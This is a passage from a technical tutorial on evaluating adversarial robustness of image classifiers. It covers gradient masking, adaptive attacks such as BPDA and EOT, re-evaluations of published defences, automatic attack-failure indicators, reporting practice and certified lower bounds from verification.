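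An attack can also fail because it averages the wrong thing. The original evaluation of Mixup inference averaged the finished perturbations from several separate attacks, and most of those perturbations were ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole blending process at every step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network had without the defence.

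Randomness also makes it less clear when an attack has succeeded. Athalye and colleagues repeated their tests on the first two defences in the table and counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10% for activation pruning and 0% for random resizing.

A defence based on generative models had the opposite problem. It misclassified unaltered MNIST images by chance about 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the answer was wrong. Part of the error rate under attack came from these random mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random choices, which did not affect the defence's accuracy, and their attack then succeeded on every image.

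### Gradients that vanish or explode

Other defences run a long computation to clean an image before classifying it. The gradient passes backwards through every stage, and each stage multiplies it. If 100 stages each multiply it by 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about 80 million times. Taking the gradient's sign corrects the size of a step, but it can't recover a gradient that has become zero or is mostly rounding error.

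PixelDefend used an image-generating network to clean each input by moving it towards more probable images. Its designers thought an attack on the whole system was impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed to calculate them. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by using BPDA to skip the cleaning step on the backward pass.

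Skipping the cleaning step works because its output is close to its input. The attacker can also search only among images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged. If a generator h produces such images from a code z, the attacker can optimise z without computing the gradient of the cleaning step.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image its generator can find. They found adversarial images that the generator could produce, which would defeat the defence if its search were perfect. The real search is imperfect and sometimes changed these images. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy came from imperfections in the search, so improving the search could make the defence weaker.

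### Training that bends the loss

A network can also learn misleading gradients without any special component. Single-step adversarial training can cause this because it tests the network only at the point that FGSM reaches.

Suppose a network gives an input a score of 0.03 − 0.4d when the attacker changes its single value by d, and the answer is right when the score is positive. FGSM with ε = 0.4 moves to d = 0.4, where the score is −0.13. Training then has to raise the score at that point. It could make the slope shallower, which would make the network more robust, or it could bend the line into 0.03 − 0.4d + d², the score in the earlier one-value example.

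The bent curve gives 0.03 at d = 0.4, so the network now classifies the FGSM example correctly and the training loss falls. But it still misclassifies the input when d is between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest adversarial change has increased only from 0.075 to 0.1, even though FGSM at the training ε no longer finds an adversarial example. Accuracy under FGSM can then rise with ε, as in the earlier example.

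A random first step made the attack so much stronger on the hardened ImageNet network from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* because it moved the attack away from the bend around the original image. Training on multi-step attacks makes the shortcut less useful because PGD can stop at a harmful point partway along the curve.

Multi-step training can still leave misleading gradients under a norm not used in training. For example, the L2 curve of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network turned out to be much too high, and some of the later attacks that lowered it use no gradients. One possible cause is thresholding. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can resist L∞ changes by ignoring grey levels below a threshold. An ignored pixel has a gradient of zero, even though a larger change would pass the threshold and affect the prediction. L2 attacks can make such changes because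 they can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels.

### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed adding a penalty to adversarial training for ImageNet when a network gives different logits to an image and its adversarial version. The paper claimed state-of-the-art accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a released model whose designers had claimed 27.9% accuracy against targeted PGD at an L∞ limit of 16/255. Engstrom and colleagues first raised the number of steps in the designers' own code from 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy considerably. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network chose the attacker's class 98.6% of the time.

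They plotted accuracy for this network and an ordinarily trained baseline from ε = 0 to 16/255. At 16/255, accuracy was roughly 0% for both. The attack needed more steps on the network trained with logit pairing, whose loss was sometimes lower and bumpier close to the original image. At that limit, logit pairing had made adversarial examples slower to find but had not made them rarer.

Unlike Dong and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues would not count this slowness as a benefit. They reject limits below several thousand steps, arguing that a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their view fits a white-box attacker who can run the network on her own computer, since she can easily run the extra steps.

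Engstrom and colleagues also found that logit pairing differs from the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. It trains partly on clean images, and it creates adversarial examples by aiming for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss in any direction. Engstrom and colleagues didn't test whether either difference caused the failure.

The designers acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 27.9% and 0.6% were therefore measured on different networks. The experiment shows that the released model was not robust, but it doesn't show how far accuracy would have fallen on the unreleased models.

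### Attacks designed for the defence

Most of these re-evaluations used an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs after studying how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that their design made misleading. The researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its creators said they had never intended as a defence.

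The other two defences used adversarial training, and the researchers could not disprove either claim. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031.

Adaptive attacks then became common. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested with them in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. The researchers still defeated all 13 recent defences they picked from three leading conferences. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, but had not adapted it to their own.

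The 13 defences included k-winners-take-all, Mixup inference, ME-Net and the defence that used class codes. The next table shows some of the others. Detection results assume that the defence is allowed to reject suspicious inputs.

| Defence | Originally reported | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained to disagree (ADP), CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.01 | 48.4% accuracy | 0% accuracy |
| Ensemble of low-precision networks, CIFAR-10 | 13.5% accuracy at L∞ 0.1 | 1.5% accuracy at L∞ 0.031 |
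| Image compression by Fourier transform, MNIST | Over 75% accuracy with 55 altered pixels | Median of 14.8 altered pixels needed, about the same as without the defence |
| Detector based on added noise, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Adversarially trained detectors used as a classifier, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 55% accuracy | 37% accuracy |

Attacks on ADP could use its gradients unchanged. Its designers had run PGD for ten steps of ε/10, which together cover too little distance to cross the allowed range from a random start. This probably explains why BIM, which starts at the original image, had done better than PGD in their tests. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack twice more lowered it to 7%. Adding an attack that follows the decision boundary lowered it to 5%, and repeating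 that attack lowered it to zero.

The noise detector adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change too much in a suspicious direction. Adversarial images usually fail this test because they are either too close to the decision boundary or too far on the wrong side of it. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught at most 17% of these images. Adding EOT, which averages gradients over the random noise, reduced the detection rate to zero. The detector's designers had tried averaging gradients in a standard PGD attack without success.

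An attack can fail because it has the wrong goal, even if it searches well. The adversarially trained detectors in the last row give each class a score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The designers attacked them by trying to raise the highest wrong score. If an attack raises a wrong class's score from 3 to 7 but also raises the true class's score from 5 to 9, the prediction is still correct. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the others. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts then lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so they thought the remaining 37% was probably close to the true value.

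Several designers combined their defence with adversarial training and reported a large gain. But for thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all and ME-Net, the combination turned out to be weaker than adversarial training alone. ME-Net's accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 32%, whereas adversarial training alone gave the same architecture more than 40%.

The designers of 12 of the 13 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the remaining defence did not reply to the researchers' first message. Tramèr and colleagues did not claim that every idea was worthless. For example, the classifier inside ME-Net kept about 10% accuracy at 8/255 even without the random reconstruction, which is unusual for a network with no adversarial training. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences.

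### A recent defence and a faulty attack

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, the defence that Fort helped to design, classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. Classifiers attached to different layers of the network each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax adjusts them so that no layer or class dominates, then keeps only the third-highest score for each class. The gradient therefore passes through only a few of the layers, and these may change from one step of the attack to the next.

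In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 images from each dataset at 8/255. The table shows how accuracy changed as they improved the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
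| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop in measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average of the scores. The researchers computed adversarial images on this modified copy and then tested them on the real defence. Replacing a component in both the forward and backward passes had weakened attacks on some earlier defences, but it worked here. The final figures come from only 100 images, so they have a sampling error of about six or seven points, much smaller than the drop from the accuracy under AutoAttack.

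These figures come from a corrected attack that fixes the bug Fort found in the first version. Fort's result on CIFAR-100 was higher, but he tested a stronger version of the defence, so both results may be right. The original paper also reports higher accuracies for larger, unreleased models.

One argument that the defence worked was that unlimited attacks on it produced images that looked like the target class. Many robust networks have this property, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can have it without being robust.

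They also note that every defence of this kind that lacked a proof had eventually failed, except adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to large models.

### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a long computation. It adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise in many small steps. This is meant to remove the adversarial change as well, before the image reaches the classifier. Storing every step for the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations approximated the gradient or skipped the purification altogether.

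DiffPure, a leading defence of this type from 2022, used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps during the backward pass instead of storing them. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the gradient's accuracy then depends on the numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) presented what it called the first effective attack on such defences.

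*ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purification defence, describes the adjoint method used to attack DiffPure as flawed and a later replacement as incomplete because the replacement did not compute the full gradient. Computing the full gradient requires checkpointing, which stores only some steps and recomputes the rest. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined checkpointing with EOT and found that DiffPure and a similar defence performed worse than their designers had claimed.

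Averaging over all the randomness can weaken an attack. Suppose half of the random purifications have a gradient of +1 for a pixel and the other half have −1. The average is zero, although moving the pixel either way would help against half of them. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this problem in EOT attacks and instead concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

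Many evaluations also test each adversarial image only once. If a purified image fools the classifier 20% of the time, the classifier will pass a single test 80% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. This matters less for systems that limit repeated attempts. The evaluator should also submit clean images the same number of times, because a 5% chance of error on a clean image becomes a 40% chance of at least one error over ten tries.

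In *DiffBreak* (2024; published at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue that purification appears robust because evaluations use inaccurate gradients and test each input only once. They also argue that gradient attacks target the diffusion model more than the classifier, so the purified image is itself adversarial. *DiffBreak* reports that the defence collapses once the evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions. This conclusion is stronger than that of the 2024 re-evaluations, perhaps partly because *DiffBreak* allows the attacker more than one attempt.

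### Misleading gradients in TRADES training

Masking can also affect TRADES, one of the most widely used forms of adversarial training. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, summarises 2025 work by Li and colleagues, which found that TRADES can lead to overestimates of robustness with certain choices of batch size, learning rate and weight on the penalty for changing the network's prediction. Li and colleagues propose adding random noise to the training images to reduce the problem.

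The penalty may explain why this happens. Like the penalty in adversarial logit pairing, it compares the network's outputs on an image and on an altered version of that image. A network can lower such a penalty by becoming robust, or by making the training attack fail to find an altered version that changes its outputs.

Talluri also describes a related problem called imbalanced gradients. The difference of logits has two parts, the true class's logit and the highest wrong one. If one part has a much larger gradient, the attack mostly follows that gradient, even when changing both logits would work better. Talluri reports that an attack that handles the two parts separately did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The accuracy measured under AutoAttack can therefore be too high even for networks whose gradients are neither random nor zero.

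The findings on TRADES apply to particular settings and do not show that TRADES training fails in general. One network trained with TRADES can have misleading gradients when another does not, so a successful test of one is not enough to trust the measured accuracy of the other.

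## Checking the attack and reporting the curve

An evaluator can often detect a faulty attack before finding the cause by comparing attacks whose results should come out in a known order. The table lists these comparisons in a practical order, starting with those that use only the curve.

| Check | Expected result | What a violation suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy at successive values of ε | It never rises | Attack settings that suit only some values of ε | Adjust the step size and repeat |
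| Extend the curve to very large ε | Accuracy reaches zero | Zero gradients, or steps too short to cover the range | Measure how far each failed attack moved its image |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps fool more inputs | A step size that is too large, or an error in the multi-step program | Plot the loss at each step for a few inputs |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy barely changes | An attack that stopped too early | Keep doubling until accuracy levels off |
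| Add random restarts | Accuracy barely changes | A loss with many separate peaks | Add more restarts and try another loss |
| Try random noise | It fools no input that the gradient attack missed | Useless gradients near those inputs | Inspect the gradients |
| Try a gradient-free attack | It fools almost no input that the gradient attack missed | Gradient masking | Find the component responsible and replace it on the backward pass |
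| Try examples computed on other networks | They fool almost no input that the gradient attack missed | Gradient masking | Use the other network's gradients to guide the attack |

### Why the results have an order

Each expectation holds because the stronger attacker has every option the weaker one has. A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does. An attacker with full access to the network can also stop after one step, add random noise, ignore the gradients, or submit images computed on another network, so her best attack must do at least as well as any of these.

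Real attacks follow this order less strictly. An attack with twenty restarts includes the one with ten if the program draws the same starting points. A 200-step run of PGD likewise includes the 100-step run if it starts at the same point, keeps the same step size and saves its best result. But APGD schedules its step-size checks according to the total number of steps, so a longer run can take a different path and fail on an image where a shorter run succeeded.

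Small reversals are usually harmless. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one hardened network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, was 20.56% accurate after 20 steps of PGD and 20.63% after 100. The difference is about seven images in 10,000, which different random starts could explain. Any reversal proves that the supposedly stronger attack missed some adversarial examples, so the evaluator should add them to the attack frontier. A reversal doesn't prove gradient masking, because a bug or a bad step size can have the same effect.

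The order also depends on the attack targeting the quantity being measured. Kang and Baek scored their spiking object detector by mean average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects and draws few wrong boxes. Ten steps of PGD lowered the score from 0.528 to 0.042, but 100 steps of APGD lowered it only to 0.056. Both attacks were designed to reduce the detector's total confidence, not its precision, so APGD could reduce confidence more and still lower precision slightly less.

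### Comparing attacks on each input

Average accuracy can hide images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails. Suppose that the gradient attack leaves 500 of 1,000 images correctly classified and the gradient-free attack leaves 600 (invented numbers), so the gradient attack is stronger on average, as expected. If the gradient-free attack still fools 80 of the 500 images that survived the gradient attack, true robust accuracy is at most 42%. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images when the gradients are useful, and advise the evaluator to look for what these images have in common.

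For the noise test, they suggest sampling random points far from the original image and reducing the maximum distance each time one fools the network. They recommend a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images. At 200,000 samples, this takes 20 million forward passes, about a hundred times as many passes as 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images. If noise fools the network on an image where PGD failed, PGD needs repair, but noise is such an inefficient search that we can conclude little when it fails.

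Gradient-free attacks search more efficiently. ZOO estimates the gradient from the network's scores on slightly altered inputs. SPSA randomly changes all the input values at once. It can work on loss surfaces too rough for ZOO, but its settings are hard to tune. Both attacks need the scores, so they can fail if a defence hides or rounds them. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

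These attacks did poorly against randomised defences in 2019, so their failure against one is weak evidence about the gradients. Instead, the evaluator can fix the random choices and attack the resulting network. If that attack fails too, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Once it works, she can restore the randomness gradually and check that the success rate starts to fall.

For the transfer test, the source network should be as similar as possible to the target and trained on the same data. If a defence adds layers to a baseline, the baseline is a good source. An adversarially trained network is also a good source. Images that fool several sources at once transfer better than images that fool only one. The source should misclassify the images with high confidence, because an image barely across the source's decision boundary may be on the correct side of the target's.

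In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), a transfer test showed that an early version of a defence was not robust. The defence replaces a network's last layer with a rule that compares an image's features with a prototype, or typical set of features, for each class. The early version built its prototypes only from the old last layer's predictions on the current batch. It appeared robust, but images computed to fool the old last layer also fooled the defence. The final version also uses prototypes averaged over the training set. Wang tests it with the Square attack and with images computed on two substitutes, the old last layer and a smoother copy of the defence.

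The evidence is weaker when transferred images fail. Kang and Baek argue that their detector's gradients are not masked, partly because images computed on other detectors had almost no effect on it. But the other detectors work differently, so their images might not have transferred even if the gradients were masked. Better evidence is that longer gradient attacks removed steadily more detections. Kang and Baek left gradient-free attacks, which would test the claim more directly, to future work.

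### Tracing a flat curve to its cause

Suppose an evaluator attacks a CIFAR-10 network under L∞, using 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. The numbers in this example are invented.

| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 71% | 55% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The attack is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, run from the original image for 20 steps of size ε/10. As ε grows, accuracy never rises, but it levels off at 40%. The evaluator extends the sweep to 128/255, just past 0.5. At that size, every image can be turned the same grey, so true accuracy can't exceed 10%. The measured accuracy is still 40%, so the attack has missed adversarial examples for at least 300 images.

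She doubles the number of steps, then runs the attack five times, and accuracy stays at exactly 40%. All five runs start from the original image, so they repeat the same computation, and their agreement isn't evidence that the attack has converged.

Next she lists the images that survived and finds the same 400 at every ε from 8/255 upwards. To help separate the possible causes, she measures for each one the largest change to any pixel between the original and the attack's final image.

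| Change to the surviving images | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Zero | The gradient is zero, or the program never applied the change |
| The same amount at every large ε, well below the limit | The steps are too short or too few |
| Up to the limit, while the loss jumps up and down | The steps are too large, or the network is random or discontinuous |
| Up to the limit, while the loss rises and levels off | The attack has the wrong loss or is stuck at a local peak, or the network is robust at this ε |

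Here the change is zero for all 400 images, which rules out short steps. The evaluator tries other attacks on these images at 64/255. Random noise fools the model on 90 of them, Square fools it on 371, and adversarial images computed on the baseline fool it on 388. So adversarial examples exist that the gradient attack does not find.

She then prints the gradients for ten surviving images and ten on which the attack succeeded. They are exactly zero for the survivors and nonzero for the others. On every surviving image, the highest logit is more than 104 above the second, so the zeros come from underflow. She changes the loss to the difference of logits, adds a random start and repeats the sweep.

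| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 90% | 71% | 55% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Repaired attack | 90% | 58% | 33% | 12% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The repair also lowers accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255, where the first curve looked normal. If the evaluator had only cut off the flat part, she would have kept figures that were 13 and 22 points too high. She now repeats the other checks at 8/255. Doubling the number of steps finds adversarial examples for two more images, and the Square attack finds one for another, so accuracy falls from 12.0% to 11.7%.

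If the cause is still unclear, the evaluator can remove the components meant to provide security and attack what remains, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. If the network still looks robust, the remaining components are probably interfering with the attack. They also advise testing any new attack on a defence already known to be weak.

### Automatic indicators of attack failure

Some of this diagnosis can be automated. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six tests that check the attack while it runs.

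| Indicator | Condition that triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it | Replace the component on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average very close to the input | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack fooled the network at some step but returned an image that doesn't | Save the best point |
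| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps gave at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute network but not the real one | Attack a substitute that includes the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on ε | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten inputs before the full attack, because useless gradients would waste the computation. After the attack, she checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails for no clear reason, she runs it on another small sample without a limit. Small samples can miss a fault that affects few inputs. If 5% of inputs have zero gradients, ten random inputs will include none of them about 60% of the time.

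To test stability, the evaluator computes the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the input. The indicator is triggered if the loss at these points differs from the loss at the input by more than 10% on average. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at the input and, using four points for simplicity, 0.40, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45 nearby. The relative changes are 20%, 40%, 10% and 10%, which average 20%, so the indicator is triggered. In the experiments by Pintor and colleagues, the average was about 41% for k-winners-take-all, 100% for a defence that randomly transforms images, and roughly 3% or less for the others, so a somewhat higher or lower threshold would have flagged the same defences.

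The indicator for incomplete optimisation uses the best loss found so far. If that loss rises from 0.4 at the start to 1.9 at step 90 and 2.0 at step 100, the last ten steps account for about 6% of the improvement (0.1 out of 1.6). In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so any improvement triggers the indicator.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 inputs each, then repaired the attacks. The table shows each defence's accuracy under each attack. The first defence was for MNIST, and the others were for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

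| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| ADP ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of unstable predictions | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with an altered output layer | 74% or 85% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
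| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The paper gives two accuracy figures for the JPEG defence under the original attack, but accuracy under the repaired attack is far below both. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator, while two evaluations that the researchers considered sound triggered none. In those two, accuracy under attack was 0% for an ordinary network and 48% for an adversarially trained one.

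Neither version of APGD was reliable alone. Accuracy was still 99% on distillation when APGD used cross-entropy, and 68% on the detector when it used the ratio loss. On k-winners-take-all, two indicators were still triggered after the repair, which suggests that accuracy could fall below 9%. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that defence's accuracy to almost zero by averaging the gradient over ten times as many points.

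This is a favourable test of the indicators, because most of the defences had known faults and the researchers could copy published repairs. The best evidence that the method finds new faults comes from Deep Neural Rejection, which nobody had broken before and which four of the researchers had helped to design.

Silent success, where an attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different point that fails, was common. Pintor and colleagues examined versions of PGD in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), and all of them returned the last point instead of the best one. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, returning the last point discarded a successful example for 23% of the inputs.

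The researchers also ran APGD on six published CIFAR-10 networks that were claimed to be robust. Even without a limit on ε, the attack failed on at least two of the ten inputs for every network, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. The warning was justified for the confidence-calibrated defence of Stutz and colleagues, which had 90% accuracy under APGD but 0% under other attacks that Scionis and colleagues later ran. The conclusion is too strong for the other five networks, which kept between 47% and 65%, because a search can get stuck far from the original image without having missed anything within 8/255. The failure is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show how much accuracy would fall.

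### Why passing every check is not proof

Carlini and colleagues say their 2019 checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. There are probably completely ineffective defences that would meet every item. Some of the strongest defences known at the time, including the networks of Mądry and colleagues, do not meet them all. The checks compare attacks with one another, so they cannot reveal adversarial examples that every attack in the comparison misses.

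Results from Gonçalves and colleagues show how an attack can seem to converge too early. They took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and added a module that rescales its internal signals. The table compares accuracy at 8/255 with and without the module.

| Attack | Without the module | With the module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1% | 58.7% | 9.5 points |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.5% | 57.0% | 9.5 points |
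| Carlini-Wagner attack, 30 steps | 48.2% | 52.3% | 4.1 points |
| AutoAttack | 44.3% | 47.3% | 3.0 points |

Taking five times as many PGD steps lowered the accuracy of the network with the module by only 1.7 points, but switching to AutoAttack lowered it by another 4.7. Without the module, the same switch raised accuracy slightly. The module's gain fell from 9.5 points to 3.0 under AutoAttack, and an attack designed for the module might reduce it further. The evaluator should therefore repeat the step-doubling check with at least one other loss.

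### What to report

Readers need enough information to repeat the attack and recognise its weaknesses. The table lists what to report, using the invented CIFAR-10 evaluation as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Norm and units | L∞, on pixel values from 0 to 1 before normalisation |
| Values of ε | 0, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 |
| Test inputs | 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, including those misclassified without an attack |
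| Clean accuracy | 90% on the same images |
| Attack settings | Untargeted PGD on the difference of logits, 40 steps of ε/10, best point saved |
| Restarts | Five random starts per image |
| Other attacks | Square with 5,000 queries, and images computed on the baseline |
| Main result | Share of images that survive every attack, at each ε |
| Code | Attack program, library versions, random seeds and the tested network's parameters |

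The main result should be the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every attack, not the lowest accuracy under any single attack. For the network with the module, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 52.3% accuracy under their strongest single attack apart from AutoAttack, but only 51.0% of images survived all their own attacks. AutoAttack alone lowered accuracy to 47.3%, and combining it with their own attacks could lower it further.

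Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. When evaluators compare a new defence with earlier ones, they ask them to quote the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each earlier defence, such as 80% if a later attack reduced a claimed 99% to that figure. A claim of general robustness to image changes also needs tests outside the chosen norm, such as small rotations and shifts. An evaluator can try many combinations of these without using gradients, so masked gradients don't affect the result.

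They also recommend releasing the exact network tested and a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an input. The researchers who re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The dispute over adversarial logit pairing showed that releasing a different network doesn't solve this problem.

Evaluators with limited computing power can take shortcuts if they disclose them. Wang, who had a single graphics card, ran a reduced AutoAttack on 25% of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB. Wang estimates that this makes the reported accuracies about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench.

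Unlike the other two shortcuts, using fewer images is as likely to lower measured accuracy as to raise it. With 2,500 images, the margin of error is about ±1.7 points at 74% accuracy and ±1.9 at 43%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network scored 74.1% in Wang's test and 73.71% on all 10,000 images. The difference fits the half-point estimate, but it is so small that the choice of images alone could explain it.

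Wang argues that the shortcuts don't affect comparisons because every network had the same settings. This is true only if the shortcuts weaken the attack equally on every network. The half-point estimate presumably comes from the unmodified networks, since only they have leaderboard scores. The new defence makes a network's output change abruptly, which hinders gradient attacks, so omitting 60 steps may weaken the attack more on networks with that defence.

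The reported gains on the two datasets range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. A gain of 0.4 points is about ten images out of 2,500, which the paired test could distinguish from chance only if the two networks gave different results on no more than about 26 images. A gain of 5.6 points, or 140 images, is too large to come from sampling, although a stronger attack might reduce it. Because the defence builds its prototypes partly from the other images in a batch, readers also need to know the batch size used in testing and whether every image in the batch was attacked. Publishing the result for each image would let readers run the paired test themselves.

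## Lower bounds from verification

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a lower bound has to come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within ε makes the network misclassify a given input. The network's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the verifier succeeds. Plotting certified accuracy against ε gives a second curve below the one from the attack, and the true robust accuracy curve lies between them.

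Suppose an attack at a given ε leaves 480 of 1,000 images correctly classified, and a verifier proves 410 of those safe. The other 70 are undecided, so true robust accuracy is between 41% and 48%. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can raise the lower bound.

Comparing the two curves can also reveal errors. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both figures for its networks and points out that accuracy under AutoAttack can't be lower than certified accuracy. If it is lower on the same images, one of the programs has an error.

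### Bound propagation

The fastest verifiers work through the network layer by layer, computing a range that contains every value each neuron could take. The simplest version uses interval arithmetic. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) and an L∞ limit of 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₃ between 0.3 and 0.5.

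To get the lowest possible value, the verifier takes the lowest input where the weight is positive and the highest where it is negative:

lowest value = 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

highest value = 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

The whole range is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. For a single neuron like this one, the range is exact.

Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds when neurons share inputs. Suppose we add a second neuron that outputs x₁, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, and the network's score is the first neuron minus the second. The network is right when the score is positive, and the score on the unaltered input is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Interval arithmetic puts the lowest score at 0.55 − 0.7 = −0.15, so the proof fails. But the network is robust here, because its score equals x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, which never falls below 0.05. The interval bound is too low because it uses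 x₁ = 0.5 in the first neuron and x₁ = 0.7 in the second, although x₁ has only one value in any real input. Interval arithmetic can prove robustness only up to ε = 0.067, although the smallest adversarial change is 0.12. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an adversarial example exists.

Better methods bound each neuron by linear expressions in the inputs instead of plain numbers. In this example, x₁ partly cancels, so the method finds the correct minimum of 0.05. Unstable neurons, whose range includes both negative and positive values, are still difficult. At ε = 0.3, the first neuron is unstable because it ranges from −0.15 to 1.95. For these neurons, the verifier has to enclose the bend in the ReLU between straight lines, and the slack this adds grows from layer to layer.

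Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting an unstable neuron into two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the bounds are tighter. The verifier keeps splitting neurons until it proves every case safe, finds an adversarial example, or runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verifiers that combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors again performed best.

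### Exact search

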